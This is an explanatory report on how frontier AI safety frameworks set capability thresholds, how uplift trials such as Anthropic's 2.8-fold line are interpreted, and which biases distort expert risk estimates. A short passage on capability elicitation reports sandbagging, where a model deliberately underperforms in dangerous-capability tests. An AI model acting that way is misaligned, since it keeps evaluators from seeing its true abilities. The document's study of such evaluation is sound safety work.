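# Bias in the expert probability judgments behind frontier AI safety thresholds

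## What do frontier safety frameworks ask experts to judge?

A frontier safety framework is a public policy in which an AI company ties its safeguards to what its frontier models can do or the risk they pose. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The company names a few dangers, usually biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger, it describes a level of ability it would find concerning and the protections it plans to have ready once a model reaches that level. Typical protections are filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

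Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The paper lists twelve companies with a published policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

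A framework is only useful if someone can tell when a model has reached the level it describes. A company can test how many laboratory questions a model answers correctly or how many software flaws it finds. But the frameworks are about weapons, attacks and deaths, which no test measures directly, so biologists, security researchers and company staff have to judge what the test results mean for those risks.

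### Why companies set thresholds on capability

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. An AI company that did the same might promise that its model has less than, say, a one in ten thousand chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people.

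Hardly anyone in AI sets risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, gives the companies' own account of why in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It grants that risk thresholds have the most direct link to what society cares about, but says the risk is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators have long records of failures and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI developers have almost no historical data, expect kinds of failure that nobody has seen before, and struggle to model how people and institutions will use a system. Setting the limit would also mean arguing openly about how much risk of mass death is tolerable, and the Forum thinks many parties besides the developers should be involved.

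The opposite extreme is a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one may have none. The Forum would use it at best as a first filter. The Forum also mentions outcome-based thresholds, where a company starts from an intolerable outcome and asks whether its model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to it. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and they are easier to measure than risk. The Forum calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise", and they have become the most common type.

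The compromise mostly hides the probability estimate rather than removing it. Whoever writes a capability threshold has to believe that a model at that level would make some harm too likely, and that a model just below it would not. The company makes this estimate early, when it writes its framework, and usually without giving a number. The Forum also leaves open how anyone should determine that a model has crossed a threshold, and most of the later judgment is about that.

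### What the thresholds say

The current texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8; version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework, but it was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September 2026.

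| Threshold | What the model would have to do | Words that need judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1 for short) | Help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them | "significantly help"; "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon | "functionally substitute"; "primary barrier" |
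| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Help novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
| OpenAI, Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production process without human intervention | "highly dangerous"; "comparable to" |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on them unaided, or plan and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal | "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
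| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | Possess the minimal set of abilities that a model needs to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths | "heightened risk of severe harm" |

Google DeepMind sets separate Critical Capability Levels for several areas, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe.

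Anthropic and OpenAI describe their lower weapons thresholds in similar terms, but the thresholds differ slightly. OpenAI asks whether novices could create a known threat, while Anthropic asks about creating or obtaining a weapon and then deploying it. Anthropic's threshold involves more steps, so a beginner could fail at more points. An expert could reasonably conclude that a model had crossed one threshold and not the other.

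Researchers measure "help" and "assistance" as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other available tools. They report it as a difference or a ratio. If 10 in 100 novices complete a task without the model and 20 in 100 complete it with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points, or twofold. If the numbers are 1 and 2 in 100, the uplift is still twofold but only one percentage point. Neither company's threshold wording specifies how large the difference or ratio must be for help to count as "significant" or "meaningful", although Anthropic's evaluators have used a 2.8-fold uplift as a cutoff.

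An uplift trial measures uplift by giving some participants the model and comparing them with a control group that does without it. The result depends on what the control group has instead. OpenAI compares with the tools of 2021, and for novel weapons Anthropic compares with a hypothetical world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Even a perfect trial run in 2026 couldn't give the control group the internet of 2021, so somebody has to estimate how those people would have done with it.

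Even a threshold defined in numbers requires judgment. Anthropic's most quantitative threshold is the one for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the efficiency, a combined factor of 9, so doubling the rate would bring two years' progress in one, a factor of 81. An assessor must still estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's contribution, and then decide whether automation caused the difference. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

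### Four judgments

Experts make four judgments under these frameworks: how likely an attack is, where to set the threshold, what test results imply about real harm, and whether there is enough evidence to act. These judgments should be considered separately because evidence that improves one may not improve the others.

OpenAI ties its High threshold for biology and chemistry to a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorism with known agents. To estimate that increase, an expert needs to know at least how many groups will try and what share of attempts will succeed. If ten groups try in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. A model that doubles each group's chance raises it to 0.2. If a hundred groups try, the same model raises the expected number from 1 to 2, so the same capability adds ten times as much harm. Testing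 the model cannot show whether ten groups or a hundred will try. History helps only a little, and OpenAI notes that it may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

Where to set a threshold depends partly on values. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers events on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Another company could choose a tenth of either figure, and later events could not prove that choice wrong as they can a forecast. The choice also depends on facts, since Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons rests on the assumption that scarce human expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to making them. Someone who thought the main obstacle was materials or money would set the threshold around different abilities.

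Experts also have to judge what a test result implies about real-world harm. A model might answer written questions about laboratory problems better than most specialists, but an expert still has to judge whether a novice using that model could get a procedure to work in practice. OpenAI tracks a danger under its framework only if it can find evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Whether a given test does so is again an expert's opinion, since nobody can cause the harm to check. Some results require a larger inference. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests, because biological weapons could do more damage, and also uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons.

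Tests can also understate what a model can do. Capability elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test, for instance by giving it software tools and more computing time. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put more effort into this than its own evaluators do, so it builds in conservatism. A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers deliberate underperformance in its chapter on weapons. OpenAI's proposed response to sandbagging includes assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability, which someone has to choose.

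Expert elicitation means asking people for their estimates, which can be wrong in any of the ways people's opinions can be wrong. It is a different activity from capability elicitation, despite the similar name.

Finally, experts must judge whether the evidence is good enough to act on, and the answer depends on the burden of proof. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adds safeguards only once it has shown a crossing would not add them, while a company that adds safeguards unless it can rule a crossing out would add them on the same evidence. Anthropic's recommendation for known weapons puts the burden on the developer, who should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic leaves it to whoever reviews the argument to decide how strong it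 must be.

Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, using test results, expert assessments or both, to get a warning before a model reaches those critical levels. When a model triggers an alert, experts assess how close it is. They may conclude that it needs safeguards, or that it is still far away, in which case the company can reset the alert. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

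### Astra and the critical cyber threshold

OpenAI used the stricter burden of proof in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on internal tests from the previous few days that showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models no higher than High.

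OpenAI attached no probability to the phrase "cannot rule out," which could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance. Outsiders cannot tell what probability the experts had in mind. OpenAI still tightened security around the model and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard.

OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. By September 1 it had concluded that the model did, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that measures whether a model can build attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it also tested Astra on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor. In later assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended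 operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

The expert-led demonstrations that OpenAI described are good evidence, and much closer to real attacks than a written exam is, but they don't show by themselves that a model meets the threshold. OpenAI's wording calls for attacks on "many" hardened critical systems and for flaws "of all severity levels", while the demonstrations involved a browser and an operating system. Somebody judged that a model able to break those could break many others. That inference seems sound given how much effort goes into defending such software, and it errs on the side of caution. But a different panel might have wanted to see an attack on a power-grid controller or a bank's servers before agreeing.

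OpenAI then immediately had to judge its safeguards, because its 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate ones. OpenAI held back some of the work, continued some under stricter controls, and then concluded that its protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". An internal advisory group makes recommendations on this judgment, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first notice, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra its first at the Critical level.

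### What the law adds

Companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but two legal texts now affect them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of each serious risk. They don't have to give a single number and can instead use a word on a scale, such as "moderate", or a range of percentages.

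California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for that risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It prescribes no method for estimating the probability, so someone has to interpret "foreseeable and material", as with "significantly help".

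The legal threshold of fifty casualties is far lower than the companies' own thresholds, and OpenAI's is in the thousands. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to cover its legal duties. This document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also deals with the statutory definitions elsewhere. An expert who advises one of these companies may therefore have to judge the same model against two different thresholds of harm.

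### Calibration, bias and scatter

The usual standard for judging probabilities is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% probability, about 20 should happen. If 50 happen, the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

Checking the accuracy of such estimates requires many events with known outcomes, and there have been few catastrophic attacks. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Although these estimates differ tenfold, the first implies about a 90% chance of no attack over ten years, and the second about 99%. A decade without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

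Such estimates can be wrong because of bias, which is error that tends in one direction, or scatter, which is random disagreement around the right answer. Suppose the true probability of an event is 4%. Five experts who answer 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7% disagree widely, but their average is exactly right. Another five who answer 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14% agree quite well, but their average is three times the true value. To someone who doesn't know the true probability, the second group looks more trustworthy because its answers are closer together.

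The difference decides whether asking more people helps. If *n* experts share a bias *b*, and their individual errors around it are independent with variance *σ*², then the expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

A larger panel reduces the random error in the experts' combined estimate, but not the bias they share. If a hundred experts have all read the same alarming papers, or all work for the same employer, their combined estimate can be very stable and still be wrong.

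The direction of the experts' error also determines who is harmed. If they underestimate the risk, the safeguards arrive after the model has crossed the safety threshold, and the public is exposed in the meantime. If they overestimate it, the company delays a useful product, and the model refuses to help legitimate biologists and security researchers.

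## How was a numerical line for weapons uplift chosen?

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons depends on the words "significantly help", and the company has put a number on them. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) includes a table of test results that sets the line at 2.8-fold uplift for a trial in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. This is the line for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's name for the stronger safeguards it applies to models that may have reached the threshold.

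Few companies have published a number like this for others to criticize. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### Where 2.8 came from

The trial took place before May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the test report released with those models, gives two cutoffs. Uplift of 2.8-fold or less "would keep risk at acceptable levels", and uplift of fivefold or more "would create significant additional risk". A result between the two is inconclusive. The February table omits the fivefold cutoff and labels 2.8 the ASL-3 threshold, so the top of the acceptable range now looks like the point where significant additional risk begins.

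Anthropic had already used both lines for its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that model's system card, Anthropic explained that the lines applied to a "real-world" uplift trial. But the trial it ran was a writing exercise, which leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and the persistence an attacker would need. Anthropic kept roughly the same lines and called this conservative, because doing well in a writing exercise is easier than doing well in practice.

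That argument holds only if the model multiplies people's performance on paper at least as much as in the real world, and it might not. For example, if the model raised the share of novices who would succeed from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a tenfold uplift, their written plans might score only 2.5 times as high.

Anthropic attributes the 2.8 figure to "threat analysis" and mentions a "probabilistic model" that it uses to translate uplift in a test into uplift in the real world, but it doesn't describe either in any detail. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it withholds the specifics of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse.

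The obvious candidate for setting the line is a simple model that multiplies the number of people who try in a year (*N*), their chance of success (*p*) and the deaths per success (*D*).

expected deaths per year = *N* × *p* × *D*

Anthropic has not confirmed that it used such a model. Some of its remarks would fit one, since it estimates success rates with and without AI and counts the number of potential attackers among its main uncertainties. If the AI changes only *p*, expected deaths rise by the same factor as *p*. The highest acceptable uplift is then

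*u* = *R*ₘₐₓ / *R*₀,

where *R*₀ is the expected number of deaths without the AI and *R*ₘₐₓ is the most that the company will accept. A baseline of 100 deaths a year and a limit of 280 would give 2.8. These figures are invented, but any derivation of this kind needs both of them. One is an estimate of how dangerous the world already is, and the other is a decision about how many more expected deaths are tolerable. If the true baseline were 200, the same limit would allow only 1.4-fold uplift.

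Anthropic doubts that anyone can supply such inputs. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in the same month as the Claude 4 results, the company wrote that this risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". It was explaining why it had no numerical target for its safeguards, but the point also applies to the 2.8 uplift line, which is an expert judgment even though it is given to two digits.

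### The trial

Anthropic hired groups of 8 to 10 people through two outside firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave them up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

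The control group averaged 25% ± 13%. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported 2.53-fold uplift for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. To reach 2.8-fold uplift, the Opus 4 group would have needed to average 70%.

These are ratios of rubric scores, but a threat model requires a ratio of success rates. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, so if success means producing a plan that would work, both groups had a success rate of zero and the ratio is undefined. If instead an attack had three independent steps, and the rubric score were a person's chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all three would rise from about 1.6% to 25%, a sixteenfold uplift from the same two scores.

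The measured uplift also depends on the grading rubric. Anthropic first put the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 2.1-fold, and later at 1.53-fold under an updated Deloitte rubric. The first figure combined results from outside participants and Anthropic employees, so the rubric may not explain the whole drop. Still, Anthropic kept the line at 2.8 when the rubric changed.

### How precise is 2.53?

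Anthropic does not define the figure after the plus-minus sign in its account of either trial. It could be the limits of a plausible range for the average, the standard deviation (how much individual people's scores varied) or the standard error (how uncertain the average is). The table covers all three possibilities for Opus 4, with the control score fixed at 25%. The second and third rows assume nine people in the group and give 95% ranges.

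| If "± 13%" means | Plausible range for the Opus 4 average | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of a plausible range | 50% to 76% | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 53% to 73% | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| Standard error | 33% to 93% | 1.3 to 3.7 |

All three ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the line. The control score is also uncertain, and because it is the smaller number, an error of a few points in it changes the ratio more. With both groups' uncertainty included, even the most favorable reading (standard deviation) gives a range of roughly 1.7 to 3.7.

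The ratio is also limited because nobody can score more than 100%. With the control group at 25%, uplift could not exceed fourfold, so no model could have reached the fivefold line in this trial. Anthropic gave an alternative upper line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, since controls at 25% leave room for a gain of only 75. If it means a score of 80%, which Anthropic had used as a mark for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model would have reached it at 3.2-fold uplift.

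A stronger control group further lowers the maximum uplift a study can measure. If the controls had scored 40%, no model could have shown more than 2.5-fold uplift, so all of them would have fallen below the 2.8-fold line. Setting a line as a ratio therefore requires a rough idea of how well the controls will do.

### How errors multiply

Suppose an expert estimates risk by multiplying four inputs: the number of people who could attempt an attack, the share of them who try, the share of attempts that succeed, and the number of deaths per successful attack. If each input is double its true value, the estimate is 16 (2⁴) times the true value. A reviewer who checked the inputs one at a time might not object to any of them, because a factor of two is a modest error in this field.

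Independent errors distort the estimate much less. If each of the four inputs is equally likely to be double or half its true value, regardless of the others, there are sixteen equally likely combinations. In six, the errors cancel and the estimate is correct. In eight, it is four times too high or too low. The remaining two produce a sixteenfold error, one too high and one too low.

In general, multiplying inputs adds their errors on a logarithmic scale. If there are *k* inputs, each with error variance *σ*² on that scale, and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the total error is

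*kσ*²[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*].

If each of four inputs has a typical error of *σ*, the typical total error is 2*σ* when the errors are independent and 4*σ* when they are perfectly correlated. Adding detail to a model in the form of more inputs widens this gap, because the total error from *k* inputs grows with the square root of *k* if the errors are independent and with *k* if they are perfectly correlated.

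When the same people estimate every input, their estimates are likely to share errors. For instance, experts disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, meaning practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. Someone who thinks it is a weak barrier will give a higher estimate for the number of capable people, and probably for the success rate too. If that person is wrong, both estimates are likely to be too high.

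In an uplift ratio, errors in the estimated number of attackers and deaths per attack cancel if the AI doesn't change those quantities, because both appear in the risk with and without the AI. These errors don't cancel in the baseline risk used to set the line. If Anthropic had derived the 2.8-fold line from a baseline sixteen times too high, the line that matched its own risk tolerance would be about 45-fold. If the baseline were too low, the line would be too lax. A baseline only 2.8 times too low would leave no room for any uplift.

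A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that multiplying actors, success rates and impact is "much less informative than asking experts directly" about cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. The commenter still wants experts to explain their predictions so that others can audit them. A direct estimate avoids compounding, but it can still contain the same bias, and nobody can trace that bias to a particular input. Multiplying separate estimates therefore seems better for a public safety line, despite the extra arithmetic, because it lets people find the mistake.

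### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Claude Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, so the model passed the trial if the threshold is taken literally. But Anthropic called the result too close to rule out ASL-3 and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It mainly added classifiers (separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related content) and tighter security around the model's weights. Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level, ASL-2.

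The trial was only part of the evidence. Some of the outside experts who tested Opus 4 found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before, and it did much better than its predecessor on long virology tasks. Anthropic had also partly made the decision before the trial's result. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply safeguards to its next top model whether or not it had shown that they were necessary, because it wanted them ready before it needed them and expected to need practice in running them.

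The argument for adding safeguards without proof is that they may cost much less than the harm they would prevent. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of safeguards and *L* the expected harm they would prevent if it has. Safeguards are worth having when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*. If the harm is ten times the cost, they are worth having at any probability above 10%. On the most favorable reading of the plus-minus sign, a rough calculation gives about a 30% chance that the true ratio for Opus 4 was above 2.8, which would be enough to justify safeguards in this example.

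The drawbacks were also fairly minor and mostly reversible. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, but Anthropic could switch them off if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. Harm from an attack is not reversible, so on these facts the precautionary decision looks right.

A weakness of the rule is that poor evidence is enough to satisfy it. A small, noisy trial can rule out very little, so a company that follows the rule has no pressing reason to run a better one. By February 2026, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed, and it had not repeated the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. It was applying ASL-3 safeguards to any model at least as capable overall as Opus 4 and reserving the expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards.

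That policy has continued in substance. Anthropic reports on its *Transparency Hub* that it treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. The provisional judgment about Opus 4 became the default for stronger models. Under the February policy, the 2.8 line mattered mainly for deciding which weaker models did not need the extra safeguards.

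### Other ways to draw the line

Anthropic set some of its other lines by comparison with human experts. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the line was the experts' average score of 22.1%. Every Claude model in the comparison beat it, including Sonnet 4. Anthropic decided that passing the line was not enough to rule out ASL-2, and released Sonnet 4 under that standard. An expert baseline is easy to explain and requires no estimate of attackers or deaths, but it does not show how much harm follows when a model passes it.

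The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds recommends weighing several kinds of evidence together, because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. The Forum acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results should count as crossing a threshold. Using several tests reduces the effect of flaws in any one of them, but the decision then depends more on the judgment of whoever weighs the results.

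Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, proposes a line based on a difference in success rates. An AI system crosses it by both enabling an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory trial and helping to produce attack plans that an expert panel finds satisfactory. Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, estimates that about 1% of such graduates could already do the laboratory work, so the first condition requires an elevenfold increase, to 11%. A 2.8-fold rule would require only 2.8% of them to succeed, so with a baseline this low, the choice between a ratio and a difference matters as much as the choice of number.

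Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want one minimum line for all companies, based on expected harm. They calculate this by multiplying the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. For cyberattacks, they conclude that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network even some of the time, within a fixed computing budget. They acknowledge that their inputs are uncertain. Their starting figure for global cybercrime damage is $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many other values are their own illustrative estimates. They also ignore correlation between the stages of an attack. They applied the same method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any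 numerical line.

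## Which biases distort expert probabilities, and how strongly?

When there is too little evidence to calculate a probability, someone has to estimate it. Psychologists have studied how people make such estimates since the 1970s and have repeatedly found several errors. Most of the participants were students, and they answered questions with known answers so that experimenters could measure their errors. Nobody can test estimates of the probability of an AI-assisted attack this way. The most useful studies for safety thresholds are the smaller number done with engineers, doctors and AI researchers.

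### Ranges that are too narrow

Overconfidence means being more confident than one's accuracy warrants. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. At odds of up to 3 to 1, people were about as accurate as their odds implied. At higher odds, their confidence grew much faster than their accuracy.

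| Odds given | Correct answers if well calibrated | Actual correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% |

A 20-minute lecture on odds and calibration helped only a little. Afterward, people still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of the questions, and 83% of those answers were correct.

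If safety assessors were as overconfident as the participants, those who gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that a model was below a threshold would be wrong about one time in five. Assessors are probably less overconfident than that, because some of the questions misled almost everyone, and 30% of participants gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide is more common than suicide, which was false. A different list of questions would have made participants look less overconfident. Still, nobody knows in advance whether a question about AI risk is misleading.

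People make the same error with ranges. When experimenters ask for a range that has a 98% chance of containing the true value, it should miss 2% of the time, but it usually misses 20% to 50% of the time. Specialists can do badly at this too. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed. Seven well-calibrated engineers would have a 1 in 128 chance of all missing if their errors were independent, but these engineers were judging the same embankment, so one oddity in the clay could have thrown off all their estimates.

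The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is a closer parallel to AI risk. It estimated the probability that the core of a US nuclear reactor would melt. A review committee later concluded that the study had certainly understated its uncertainty, but the committee could not tell by how much.

Overconfidence mainly threatens the judgment of whether there is enough evidence to act. Experts who trust a narrow range will rule out a crossing too readily, so safeguards come late. A narrow range can also make the expected risk too low when the best guess is right. If an expert's uncertainty is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, with median *m* and standard deviation *s* on that scale, the expected value is

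*m* × exp(*s*²/2).

With a median of 0.1% a year and a 90% range from 0.033% to 0.3%, the expected value is about 0.12%. If the range should have run from 0.01% to 1%, the expected value is about 0.27%, more than twice as much.

### Starting from the wrong number

Anchoring is the tendency to keep estimates too close to the first number considered. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

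An asking price may influence a professional's work, though a random number rarely does. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) let real estate agents tour a house and gave them information packets with different listing prices. Agents who saw a higher price valued the house more highly, and few of them mentioned the listing price as a reason. Some of that influence may be sensible, since sellers know things about their houses, but the agents' explanations would not have helped a reviewer detect it.

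The obvious anchor for AI safety assessors is usually their rating of the previous model. Anthropic begins its February case on sabotage (harm that a model does to an organization that uses it) with prior expectations, including its experience with earlier models. That is reasonable because successive models have a lot in common. But when a new model is much more capable than the last one, an assessor who starts from the old rating and adjusts too little will underestimate what the new test results imply. Anchoring can also push an estimate up, for instance when panel members hear an alarming figure before writing down their own.

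### Vivid dangers

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can remember or imagine it, a shortcut psychologists call availability. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then estimated the death tolls of 40 other causes. They usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, which killed about 15 times as many. They also judged homicide about as common as death by stroke, although strokes killed about 11 times as many people.

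People's errors in estimating how many deaths each cause produces matched newspaper coverage. Two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did. After accounting for the true death rates, people's estimates correlated with the deaths reported in the newspapers at 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other. This doesn't prove that the coverage caused the errors, since newspapers also write about what already worries their readers.

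Epidemiologists can avoid these mistakes by consulting a table of death rates, but no such table exists for AI-assisted attacks. Biosecurity specialists spend their careers reading about weapons programs and near misses, so the examples they recall most easily are disproportionately dangerous ones, which would tend to raise their estimates of how likely an attack is. Talking about a remote danger can have the same effect. In the 1970s, scientists who worked on recombinant DNA publicly warned that engineered organisms might escape. People soon began discussing the hypothetical dangers as if they were real, and leading researchers regretted having raised them. A workshop where experts invent attack scenarios could make those scenarios seem more likely without adding any evidence.

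Availability bias lowers estimates for harms that have never happened. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which people who live and work on flood plains tended to treat the largest recent flood as the worst that could happen. An assessor who can't recall any AI-assisted attack with mass casualties may likewise find it hard to take the possibility seriously.

### Listing more ways for things to go wrong

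Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Their name for the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind is support, *s*. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

Breaking a description into its parts, called unpacking, usually increases its total support. Suppose "an attack" has a support of 1 and "no attack" has a support of 9, which gives an attack a probability of 10%. If the question instead names "an attack by one person" and "an attack by a group", which together cover the same attacks, and each has a support of 0.8, the total rises to 1.6 and the judged probability to 15%.

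Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault trees* (1978) tested how people judge probabilities when a list of causes is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, in this case the reasons a car might not start. One group of students saw six named causes and a category for all other problems, to which they assigned 7.8% of failures. Another group saw the tree without three of the named causes. They should have assigned 46.8% to "other" to cover the missing causes, but they assigned only twice as much as the first group. They gave most of the missing share to the causes they could still see. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start.

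Professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, were almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students. This is one of the more worrying results for safety assessments, because a mechanic knows far more about cars than anyone knows about AI-assisted attacks. More reassuringly, adding detail to a tree had only small effects, although splitting one cause into two made it seem more important.

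Doctors also judged a set of possible diagnoses more probable when more of them were named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors in training the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50% on average. The others saw three more diagnoses by name. Those three and the new "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above", but together they got 69%.

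The researchers also asked 52 expert physicians about a man with a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in the hospital to living more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164% instead of 100%. When medical students judged only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or not, the averages added up to 99%. So a company that asks separate experts about separate kinds of attack could get a total probability that is far too high. Asking only whether a model has crossed a threshold is less prone to this error.

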